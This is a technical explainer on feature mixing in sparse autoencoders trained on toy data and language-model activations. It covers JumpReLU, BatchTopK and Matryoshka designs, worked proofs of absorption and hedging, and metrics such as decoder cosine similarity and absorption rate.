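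### JumpReLU and narrower SAEs

In the 50-feature model, the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE stayed close to 11 over a wide range of the sparsity coefficient λ, rather than falling steadily as λ rose. Mixing, measured by how similar the decoder directions were to one another, was lowest at the true L0 and slightly above it, much as with BatchTopK.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the plateau to Anthropic's training recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, but the toy data probably contribute too. Each toy feature is either off or on at a strength near 1, so any threshold between those values produces the same firings. Silencing a latent whose feature is on at strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by less than λ, because this recipe caps the penalty for each latent. A moderate change in λ therefore has little effect. Features in a language model may vary continuously down to very weak activations,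 which would make the plateau less distinct.

Methods that work well on clean data don't always work as well on real activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined adaptive LASSO, a variant of the L1 penalty with strong theoretical guarantees when dictionary directions overlap little. It became unstable on language-model activations, where the learned directions overlap a lot. The ordinary L1 penalty shrank activations by roughly 25% at a low L0 of about 22.

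A narrow SAE also needs a lower L0 than a wide one trained on the same activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same 50 features. They expected the SAEs to use those latents for the 25 most common features, which have a combined L0 of 7.6, because that reduces the error most. Across values of k from 1 to 20, the latents were cleanest near 7.6, well below the full model's 11. Even there, the latents contained components of the 25 features that had no latent, because an SAE that is too narrow hedges at any L0. Choosing L0 well therefore removes only the mixing that comes from L0.

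### Two features by hand

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the experiments with two theorems. The simpler one concerns two perpendicular features and a tied SAE with two latents, no biases and a limit of one active latent per input. Feature f₁ is on alone with probability P₁, f₂ alone with probability P₂, and both together with probability P₁₂. When both are on, the SAE can activate only one latent for the two features.

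The proof fixes the second latent at f₂ and lets the first be a mixture, αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂, rescaled to length 1. The correct solution is α = 1. If both features have strength 1 and α is above one half, the expected squared error is

loss(α) = [P₁(1 − α)² + P₁₂(1 − 2α)²] / [α² + (1 − α)²]

In their example, P₁ and P₁₂ are both 0.4, P₂ is zero, and the remaining 20% of inputs contain neither feature. At α = 1, the SAE reconstructs f₁ perfectly when it is on alone but misses f₂ completely when both are on, so the expected loss is 0.4. At α = 0.6, the latent points along 0.83f₁ + 0.55f₂. The squared error is 0.308 when f₁ is on alone and 0.077 when both are on, so the expected loss is about 0.154. The loss is lowest at α = 0.618, where it is 0.153.

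This comparison leaves out a better dictionary. Because f₂ never occurs alone in the example, the second latent never fires, and the SAE effectively has only one latent. If training can move the second latent as well, it can point it along f₁ + f₂:

| First latent | Second latent | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | f₂ | 0.4 |
| 0.83f₁ + 0.55f₂ | f₂ | 0.154 |
| f₁ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 |

The last dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly with one active latent. It still mixes features, so the theorem's conclusion holds, but it mixes them differently from the dictionary in the proof. The parent's latent contains only the parent feature, and the child's latent contains both features, as in absorption. In the proof, the parent's latent also contains the child feature, as in hedging.

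The correct dictionary in this example would also not be optimal under an L1 penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under that penalty, with no assumptions about how the data arose. One condition is that no entry is active only when another is. The entry for f₂ would violate this condition. The example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a low L0, because it also contains a strict hierarchy.

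Independent features make a cleaner test because they have no hierarchy or correlation. If f₁ and f₂ are each on for half of all inputs, independently, then P₁, P₂ and P₁₂ are all 0.25, and both latents are now useful. The correct dictionary has a loss of 0.25, while one that keeps f₂ and replaces f₁ with 0.85f₁ + 0.53f₂ has a loss of 0.095. The shortage of active latents is therefore enough by itself to favour mixing. This follows from the proof's formula, but it is hard to reconcile with the five-feature experiment, where uncorrelated features didn't mix.

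### The general theorem

The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It again assumes a tied SAE with no biases, now with one latent per feature and a TopK limit. Starting from the correct dictionary, the proof adds a small amount ε of feature j to latent i and rescales the latent to length 1. Let mᵢ and mⱼ be the strengths of the two features. The effect on the error depends on what fires:

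| Input | Squared error in the plane of fᵢ and fⱼ | Slope at ε = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent i fires, feature j is on but the SAE leaves it out | (mᵢε − mⱼ)² / (1 + ε²) | −2mᵢmⱼ |
| Both latents fire | ε²(mᵢ² + mⱼ²) / (1 + ε²) | 0 |
| Latent i fires and feature j is off | ε²mᵢ² / (1 + ε²) | 0 |
| Latent i doesn't fire | Unchanged by ε | 0 |

Call the first case A. The expected loss then changes at the rate

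slope = −2 · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

A negative slope means that adding a little of feature j reduces the error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training that starts there will move away from it.

The derivation is valid under its assumptions, but it predicts the wrong signs. In case A, both strengths are positive by definition, so their average product is positive and the slope is always negative. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing between any two features for which case A occurs, including independent and anti-correlated ones. In the experiments, independent features didn't mix and anti-correlated features mixed negatively.

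Correlation changes how often case A occurs, and therefore the size of the slope, but never its sign. The proof relies on mᵢmⱼ being positive, so it is a mistake to conclude, as in the remark after the proof, that correlation determines the sign of E[mᵢmⱼ | A] and that anti-correlated features therefore mix negatively. There seems to be no published correction.

The result at zero correlation is weaker evidence against the theorem than it looks, because the predicted effect is small. With five independent features and an L0 of 1.8, the same formulas give a best ε of about 0.03 if only one latent can change. A cosine of 0.03 could easily look like zero in a plot. The negative mixing between anti-correlated features is harder to dismiss, because a positive effect cannot produce it.

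### What the decoder bias changes

The SAEs in the experiments had a decoder bias, which the SAE in the theorem lacks. A short extension of the proof suggests that this bias accounts for the observed signs, though the explanation that follows isn't in the paper.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the bias as recentring the inputs around the learned mean of the data, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise identifies it with a centring term. Suppose it contains an amount bⱼ of feature j. When latent j is silent, the SAE now has an error along fⱼ even if the feature is off, because the bias writes bⱼ where there should be nothing. That case had a slope of zero in the theorem, and with a bias it no longer does. Let S be all the inputs on which latent i fires and latent j is silent, whether feature j is on or off. The slope becomes

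slope = −2 · P(S) · E[(mᵢ − bᵢ)(mⱼ − bⱼ) | S]

The first bracket is positive whenever latent i fires, so the sign depends mainly on the second bracket. If feature j is stronger on average than bⱼ in these inputs, adding some of it to latent i reduces the error, while if it is weaker, subtracting some reduces the error.

The value of bⱼ comes from the same trade-off. When latent j fires, it reconstructs its feature exactly, so the bias matters only when latent j does not fire. The best value of bⱼ is the average strength of feature j on those inputs. If the SAE misses more of feature j than usual when latent i fires, latent i should then gain a positive component of feature j. If it misses less, the component should be negative.

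Suppose that, in the five-feature model with every strength equal to 1, the SAE leaves out one in ten active features at random. Feature f₀ is on for 40% of inputs, so its latent fires on 36% and is silent on 64%. Since f₀ is present but missed on 4% of inputs, the best bias is 4/64, or about 0.06. The table compares f₀ with another feature fᵢ, using the joint firing rates that normal draws with correlations of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 would produce.

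| Correlation | Inputs with both features on | Average f₀ missed when latent i fires and latent 0 is silent | Slope without a bias | Slope with the best bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 22% | 0.11 | −0.040 | −0.016 |
| None | 16% | 0.06 | −0.029 | 0 |
| Negative | 10% | 0.03 | −0.018 | +0.016 |

The last column matches the experiments, which showed positive mixing for positively correlated features, none for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated features. The same rule applies to the decoder bias in the earlier single-latent hedging experiment. f₂ had no latent of its own, so the average was over all inputs, and the bias contained exactly f₂'s firing rate of 0.2.

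The explanation works only if the bias settles near the smaller value during training, so it isn't enough to say that the bias centres the data. If the bias contained the full mean of f₀, which is 0.4, the missed amount would be below the bias in all three rows, and by this argument mixing would be negative everywhere. The explanation also covers only the first small step away from the correct dictionary, and the trained SAEs may have moved much further.

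The theorem's other restriction, tied weights, seems to matter less. The slope comes entirely from the change in latent i's decoder direction, because changing its encoder direction affects the error only in proportion to ε². Changing the decoder alone in an untied SAE therefore gives the same initial slope.

The choice of BatchTopK matters because it applies roughly the same cutoff to every input, so whether one latent fires has almost no effect on whether another does. TopK limits the number of active latents on each input separately, so a feature's latent is less likely to fire when another does. In the example with two independent features, each on for half of all inputs, the slope for one active latent is −0.25 without a bias and −0.08 with the best bias. Independent features should therefore mix to some extent in a TopK SAE even with a well-chosen bias.

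A TopK SAE can also mix features when k equals the true L0, not just when k is below it. The general theorem requires only that some inputs have more active features than k, and such inputs occur even at the true L0, as in the earlier example with five independent features. The resulting mixing could be slight. It could even be present in the TopK SAE that recovered nearly all the features in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, because that SAE only had to reach a cosine of 0.8 with each feature, and a latent with a small amount of other features mixed in would easily do so.

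Repeating the five-feature experiment with anti-correlated features and with both biases fixed at zero would directly test the bias explanation. If the explanation is right, the negative components of f₀ should become slightly positive. If they stay negative, something other than the bias must be causing them.

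## How can broken latents be detected when the true features are unknown?

On a language model, a researcher can compute an SAE's explained variance but not its MCC, recall or contamination, because those scores require planted features. The researcher can instead look for side effects of mixing. In toy models, broken latents often have similar decoder directions, change direction when the SAE gains new latents, or fire at several distinct strengths. If labels exist for at least one concept, a researcher can also look for inputs on which the concept's latent should fire but doesn't. Each of these signs reveals only some kinds of mixing.

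### Similar decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indicator that needs only the decoder. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or c_dec, is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = 2 / (h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

Here h is the width, w is a latent's decoder direction, and the sum runs over every pair of latents with i < j. If the features are perpendicular and each latent matches a different feature, c_dec is zero.

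Their proof compares this clean SAE with one whose latents share a contaminating feature g, which has no latent of its own:

wᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

Every term in the product of wᵢ and wⱼ that combines two different features is zero, which leaves γᵢγⱼ. Two latents that contain 0.2 and 0.3 of g therefore have a cosine of 0.06. The formula for c_dec uses absolute values, so positive and negative contamination can't cancel, and c_dec is above zero whenever at least two latents contain some g.

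Under superposition, c_dec is above zero even for a perfect SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that systematic mixing typically outweighs this background. Mixing must be fairly strong to outweigh it in a single pair of latents. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent contained 0.1 of the same feature, this would add only 0.01 of overlap per pair. By a rough calculation, that would still raise c_dec by about 12%, which is easy to see in an average over many pairs.

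The same averaging hides isolated faults. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so one pair of duplicates has no visible effect on the average. c_dec can show that mixing is widespread, but not which latents are broken.

In the toy model with 50 features, c_dec, averaged over five random starts, was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the features shared 40 dimensions, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, where the latents were also cleanest. c_dec changes fairly little just above the correct L0, so it is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is slightly too high.

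### The language-model sweeps

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a public text collection.

They had no true L0 to compare against, so they used sparse probing as a check. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text from a few latents. Their benchmark has more than 100 probing tasks.

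On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, much as in the toy model. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but changed little across a wide range of higher L0 values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the sharp rise began as L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near that point.

They also compared two SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion training tokens. The value of c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, c_dec rose much less for the JumpReLU SAEs, which also did much better at probing.

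Most of the public SAEs they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is around 200 to 250, and conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. This seems likely to be true in general, but the evidence comes from a few layers of two small models. Narrower SAEs also need a lower L0, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to every SAE in the survey.

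Because some of the minima of c_dec are broad, they trust it more to rule out clearly wrong values of L0, especially low ones, than to find the best value. Where labels exist, they recommend using it alongside tests such as probing. They think it is most useful for SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled benchmark.

### Mixed latents that are perpendicular

c_dec depends only on the angles between latents, so it can be zero even when every latent is wrong. Suppose the latents for two perpendicular features have the directions

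w₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

w₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Their dot product is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so c_dec is zero, as it is for the correct pair. The same is true for a dictionary of any size, because rotating the whole dictionary doesn't change the angles between its vectors.

Training doesn't always prevent this, because the pair above can reconstruct a parent and child perfectly and, if the child is common enough, has a lower L1 penalty than the correct latents. In the December 2024 experiments with too few latents, tied SAEs learned mixed latents that were mutually perpendicular. A tied latent can avoid interfering with another only by being perpendicular to it, so training pushes tied latents towards perpendicular directions whether or not those directions match features. A low c_dec is therefore weak evidence that a tied SAE is correct.

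A correct SAE can also have a high c_dec, because features in a language model may themselves have similar directions. This makes a single value of c_dec hard to interpret. It matters less when comparing SAEs of the same width on the same layer, since the features are the same.

*Tree SAE* (2026) uses a related score that is more sensitive to faults confined to a few latents. It averages each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent. A high average suggests that several latents represent the same information, which can indicate composites. For three latents that represent f₁, f₂ and their composite, this score is 0.71 and c_dec is 0.47. The difference would be much greater in a large dictionary, because c_dec averages each close pair with millions of distant ones. Rotating the whole dictionary changes neither score.

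### How inputs project onto the decoder

c_dec makes no use of the activations themselves. As a second check, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto the decoder directions and plotted a histogram of the results. They expected a narrow peak around zero if the latents are clean, since most features are absent from any one input. Mixed latents should give a wider peak.

For example, a clean latent for f₁ has a projection of 0 when f₂ or f₃ is the only active feature. If the latent also contains 0.2 of f₂ and −0.2 of f₃, its projections on those inputs are about 0.2 and −0.2. With many such components, the projections spread out on both sides of zero. This kind of reasoning supports the histograms, whereas c_dec is also supported by a curve from a toy model with a known true L0.

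They made the histograms for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| L0 | Shape around zero | Strong positive projections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Wide | No separate hump noted |
| 200 | Much narrower | No separate hump noted |
| 750 | Narrower still | A large hump, starting above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide | No separate hump noted |

The result at 750 is unusual. They suspect that L0 was simultaneously too high for some latents and too low for others, so some became cleaner while others mixed features. BatchTopK's single threshold may not suit every feature, and JumpReLU's separate thresholds may be why it works better at a high L0. They found that the spread of JumpReLU thresholds increased with L0.

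This explanation is plausible but untested. The hump could also come from latents for very common features, which would project strongly on many inputs without any mixing. A histogram that pools all latents can't distinguish these cases, but separate histograms for the latents in the hump might.

Histograms of the projections can sometimes reveal the rotation that c_dec misses. When f₂ is on alone, the latent (f₁ − f₂)/√2 has a projection of −0.71, whereas a clean latent never has a negative projection. The average squared projection is the same for the rotated and correct pairs, so the rotation shows up in the shape of the histogram rather than its width. The negative value doesn't occur if f₂ is a child that never appears without f₁.

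### Adding latents and watching the old ones move

If a latent is hedging, its decoder direction should change when the missing feature gets its own latent. Chanin and colleagues turned this prediction into a measure called hedging degree:

1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 additional latents.
2. Continue training both versions on the same text.
3. For each original latent, take the difference δ between its decoder directions in the two versions.
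4. Measure the length of the part of δ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions.
5. Subtract the same measurement for 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

hedging degree = average of (‖P_new δ‖ − ‖P_rand δ‖)

P_new and P_rand are the projections onto the new and random directions. Training the original SAE for longer controls for changes that would have happened anyway. The random directions serve as a baseline because even an arbitrary change partly overlaps with any 64 directions. In 2,304 dimensions, that overlap is about √(64/2304), or one sixth, of the length of δ.

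The measure uses the decoder because absorption does not change the decoder direction of the parent's latent. Absorption can still lower the measured value. The hedged latent in the cosine table has 0.97 of the parent and 0.24 of the child. If a new latent matches the child exactly and the old one comes to match the parent exactly, the change in the old latent has a component of about 0.24 along the new latent's direction. If the new latent instead absorbs the parent and points along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, the component is only about 0.15, even though the old latent has lost just as much of the child.

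Chanin and colleagues trained each language-model SAE on 250 million tokens, then trained both versions on 250 million more. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging degree was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, and it never reached zero.

For BatchTopK SAEs, a very low L0 increased hedging degree, but only slightly compared with the effect of width. The choice of layer also made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty reduces mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model.

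In one case, they added a latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link CSS and other kinds of file. The old latent looks like a parent that had been hedging towards one of its children.

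Hedging degree has no natural scale, and its value depends on the number of new latents, rising until that number reached about 250. The researchers chose 64 because it is small compared with 2,304 dimensions but large enough to smooth out the peculiarities of any one latent. The measure also detects mixing only with features that the new latents learn, so if thousands of features are missing, 64 latents will learn few of them.

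A change in the decoder isn't always due to hedging, either. For example, a composite latent might break up when a new latent gives the SAE a better option. The formula also uses the length of a projection, so it doesn't distinguish gaining a component from losing one. Checking the sign, as in the CSS example, would make the measure more specific. A practical drawback is that every measurement requires two further training runs.

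### Several peaks in a latent's activations

An easier check is to look at the distribution of a latent's activations. If a feature has a typical strength, a clean latent's activations should cluster around one value. A latent that mixes features may have several clusters, one for each combination of features that makes it fire.

In the December 2024 experiments, a tied SAE mixed feature 12 into the latents for features 5 and 7. Those two latents each had four peaks, while the three clean latents each had one.

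The four peaks follow from the mixture. Features 5, 7 and 12 have strengths of 15, 13 and 8. Suppose the latent for feature 7 also contains 0.3 of feature 12 and −0.045 of feature 5, which are illustrative weights. Ignoring the small correction for length, its activations are:

| Features on | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 2.4 |
| 12 and 5 | 1.7 |
| 12 and 7 | 15.4 |
| 12, 5 and 7 | 14.7 |

Feature 12 creates the gap between weak and strong activations, and the negative component of feature 5 splits each group in two. Unlike c_dec, this indicator identifies individual broken latents. It worked here even though the mixed latents were perpendicular.

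Looking for multiple peaks in a latent's activations misses clean cases of absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the parent and child latents were both broken, but each had a single peak because it fired at only one strength. Partial absorption is easier to detect because it gives the parent's latent a weaker second peak.

The peaks are also harder to distinguish in real activations because feature strengths vary. The hedged latent in the earlier example fires at 0.97 for the parent alone and at 1.21 for the parent and child together. If the strengths have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in some toy models, those two peaks merge into one.

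The researchers who proposed this indicator had little success with it on language models, and suspected that the peaks overlap or that too many features contribute to each latent. They also noted that a correct latent can have several peaks if its feature has several typical strengths or if other features point in similar directions. For example, language models can arrange weekdays in a circle, so a latent for Monday might fire a little on Tuesday because the two directions overlap. Several peaks are therefore a reason to inspect a latent, but they don't prove that it mixes features.

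### Words that a latent should recognise

Absorption makes a latent fail to fire on some inputs where it should, so finding these failures requires inputs whose correct label is known. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, which are easy to label and form a hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word.

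For each letter, they computed an absorption rate in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations to detect the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent and add more while each raises the F1 of a sparse probe by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L, from counting as absorption.
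3. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each latent were set to zero. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the linear probe.

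absorption rate = absorbed words / words the linear probe classifies correctly

In one SAE, the main "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent for the word itself fired instead. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it wrote a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. The effect vanished when the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent, so the model was using this direction. Decoder similarity alone does not provide this causal evidence.

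The researchers applied the measure to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, using versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, as the toy models predict. The researchers saw no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It misses words on which a main latent still fires weakly, and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer. Changing a latent at the original word then has little effect, even if absorption still occurs.

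To avoid these limits, Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the causal test with the share of the probe direction that a latent contributes:

share = (latent's output · probe direction) / (activation · probe direction)

This share can be summed over several latents and used at any layer. In the toy example of partial absorption, the original measure would detect no absorption because the parent's latent still fired weakly, but the child's latent would have a share of 0.78. However, the share doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

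### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, adapts the measure to include partial absorption and multiple absorbing latents, after manual inspection found cases the original missed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the SAEBench scoring rule with up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. It reports mean and full absorption separately, averaged over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which matters because spelling may not be typical of what a language model represents.

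Absorption scores from different papers are comparable only if these choices match. The cosine threshold, for example, is four times as high as in the original measure, so the latent for "short", with a cosine similarity of 0.12, would only just pass.

Other tests in the benchmark check for mixing between labelled concepts. Spurious concept removal starts with a probe trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together. It then checks whether removing a few latents can stop the probe from relying on the unwanted property. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing latents can damage the probe for one class without affecting the probes for others. SAEs that keep concepts separate should score well on both tests, yet the tests favoured different settings when Chanin and colleagues compared variants of one SAE design, and the researchers could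 not fully explain why. The benchmark's measures are all, as Chanin describes them, proxies for quality.

Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder differ, so comparing the two might also reveal absorption without labels. In the simplest toy case, the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions is 0.71 for the parent's latent, whereas it is close to 1 for a hedged latent. The researchers caution that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons, such as superposition, which may require the encoder to subtract interference that the decoder doesn't need to write.

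### Why agreement with probing is not proof

The main evidence for c_dec on language models is that its elbow coincides with the best probing performance, but the best L0 depends on the probing task. When used to predict first letters, single latents in Gemma Scope had the highest F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the elbow near 200. Editing these latents to change the model's answer worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

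These results don't directly contradict the c_dec sweeps, because the SAEs had different designs and widths and the tests used different numbers of latents. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 from their plots. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0, so F1 peaks at an L0 that balances the two, which may not be the L0 where the decoder directions are most accurate.

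A probe can also succeed on latents that match no feature. Suppose a parent feature f₁ appears with its child f₂ half the time, and both have strength 1. The table compares three SAEs that each have two latents and reconstruct the data perfectly. Each probe uses only the single best latent for its feature.

| | Correct latents | Absorption | Rotated by 45 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder directions | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 |
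| MCC | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| c_dec | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Activation peaks per latent | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Probe F1 for the parent | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Probe F1 for the child | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rotated SAE has the worst directions but scores perfectly on c_dec, reconstruction and probing. Its first latent fires at 0.71 for the parent alone and at 1.41 for the parent and child together, so a probe on that latent can detect the parent with a low threshold and the child with a high one. The only sign of a problem is the second activation peak.

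Probes that combine latents are even less likely to reveal broken latents. A probe that uses both latents would detect the parent perfectly in the absorption column too, because one latent or the other always fires when the parent is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16 latents per probe at layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. High scores there mean that a few latents together contain the information, which is useful for classification, but the individual latents could still be mixtures.

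## Which changes to training give cleaner latents?

Absorption and hedging both lower the usual training loss, so a fix has to change the loss, the architecture or L0 so that the correct latents give a lower loss than mixed ones. The simplest such change, tying the encoder to the decoder, stopped absorption in small toy models but not hedging. Most other fixes also remove one kind of mixing but leave another.

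### Nested groups of latents

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own. A larger group that includes them must then do the same, and so on up to the full SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss as

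loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α · (auxiliary loss)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents plus the decoder bias, and the sum runs over the group sizes. If the SAE has an L1 penalty, each group adds its own.

To see why this counters absorption, suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent, and the parent and child features are both active at strength 1. If the parent's latent fires, the group's reconstruction lacks only the child feature, and the squared error is 1. If the parent's latent doesn't fire, as in absorption, the reconstruction lacks both features and the error is 2. The child's latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the group.

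A separate calculation using δ, which sets the amount of absorption in the absorption proof, shows that little absorption should remain. The group's error on a joint input is 1 + δ², while the L1 penalty, counted once for the group and once for the full SAE, falls by 2λδ. The sum of error and penalty is lowest at δ = λ. With an L1 coefficient λ of 0.01, the parent's latent would therefore fire at 0.99 on joint inputs, compared with 0 under full absorption.

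This protection requires a group boundary between the parent's latent and the child's. If both are in the smallest group, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption still lowers the loss.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on 20 planted features arranged in a tree, with 20 latents and 20 dimensions. When child features fired, the latents for their parent features stopped firing in a standard SAE but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. Each Matryoshka latent's decoder direction also matched one feature, apart from small leftover components. The researchers drew ten new group sizes for every batch, so a group boundary could fall between any two adjacent latents.

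The nested loss may not explain the whole difference, because the Matryoshka SAE also had a control that steered its sparsity towards the true L0 of 1.23. The paper lists this control only for that SAE. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the same control could not be used there.

The next test used a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but also a general female-words latent that still fired on both names.

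On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used 65,536 latents in five fixed groups, the smallest with 2,048. They chose fixed groups because these scored slightly better than random ones. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The lower explained variance of Matryoshka SAEs is only weak evidence against the design, since correct latents can reconstruct worse than mixed ones. Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better on spurious concept removal and targeted probe perturbation. Most of their scores improved or stayed stable when the number of latents increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, while other designs often got worse. They took about 50% longer to train.

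*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* accepts these gains but points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same general latents in every training run or at every L0.

### Why the inner groups hedge

A small inner group hedges like any other narrow SAE, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The smallest group in the Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents, which is within the range of widths where they measured the most hedging.

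The absorption rate can't reveal this tradeoff because it counts words on which a general latent fails to fire. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, which makes the latent more likely to fire when the child is present. The fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is good evidence that the general latents have fewer gaps, but it is little evidence of how many child features are mixed into them.

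Nesting may also do little for features without a hierarchy. In the *Sanity Checks* tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered about as few planted features as BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

### Balancing the two errors

Hedging and absorption change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving each group's loss its own weight:

loss = Σₘ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)ₘ) + α · (auxiliary loss)

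Setting every β to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting β to 0 for every group except the full SAE gives an ordinary SAE. The versions in between are called balance Matryoshka SAEs.

Their first test had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent fired on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children fired on 15% of those inputs. The SAE had four latents, and its one inner group contained only the parent's latent. With β = 0, the parent's encoder contained negative components of all three children. When only the inner loss trained the parent's latent, which is the limit of a very large β, the components were positive. At β = 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

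Training started from the correct latents and used 100 million samples, so the experiment shows that the balanced loss roughly preserves the correct dictionary, but not that training would find it from a random start.

The cancellation is also limited to the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction alone, so nothing offsets hedging there, though a small β keeps it small. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows by how much. Suppose the parent's latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is on and writes f₁ + hf₂. In the full SAE, the child's latent supplies the rest of f₂. If the child is present in a share p of the parent's appearances, the weighted squared error is

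β[p(1 − h)² + (1 − p)h²] + (1 − p)h²

and it is lowest at

h = βp / (1 + β − p)

When p = 0.15, h is 0.03 at β = 0.25 and 0.08 in a standard Matryoshka SAE. An h of 0.03 is small enough to fit the description "almost perfect".

Chanin and colleagues then gave the three children different rates: 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances. Adjusting β by hand, they found that about 0.17 worked best, but the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest. The formula suggests why:

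| Child's share of the parent's appearances | h at β = 0.17 | h at β = 1 | h with the inner loss only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Hedging grows with the child's share, but the saving from absorption on each joint input is the same for rare and common children. A weight that balances hedging and absorption for one child is therefore wrong for a child with a different share. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but a latent with both rare and common children might need a weight for each parent–child pair.

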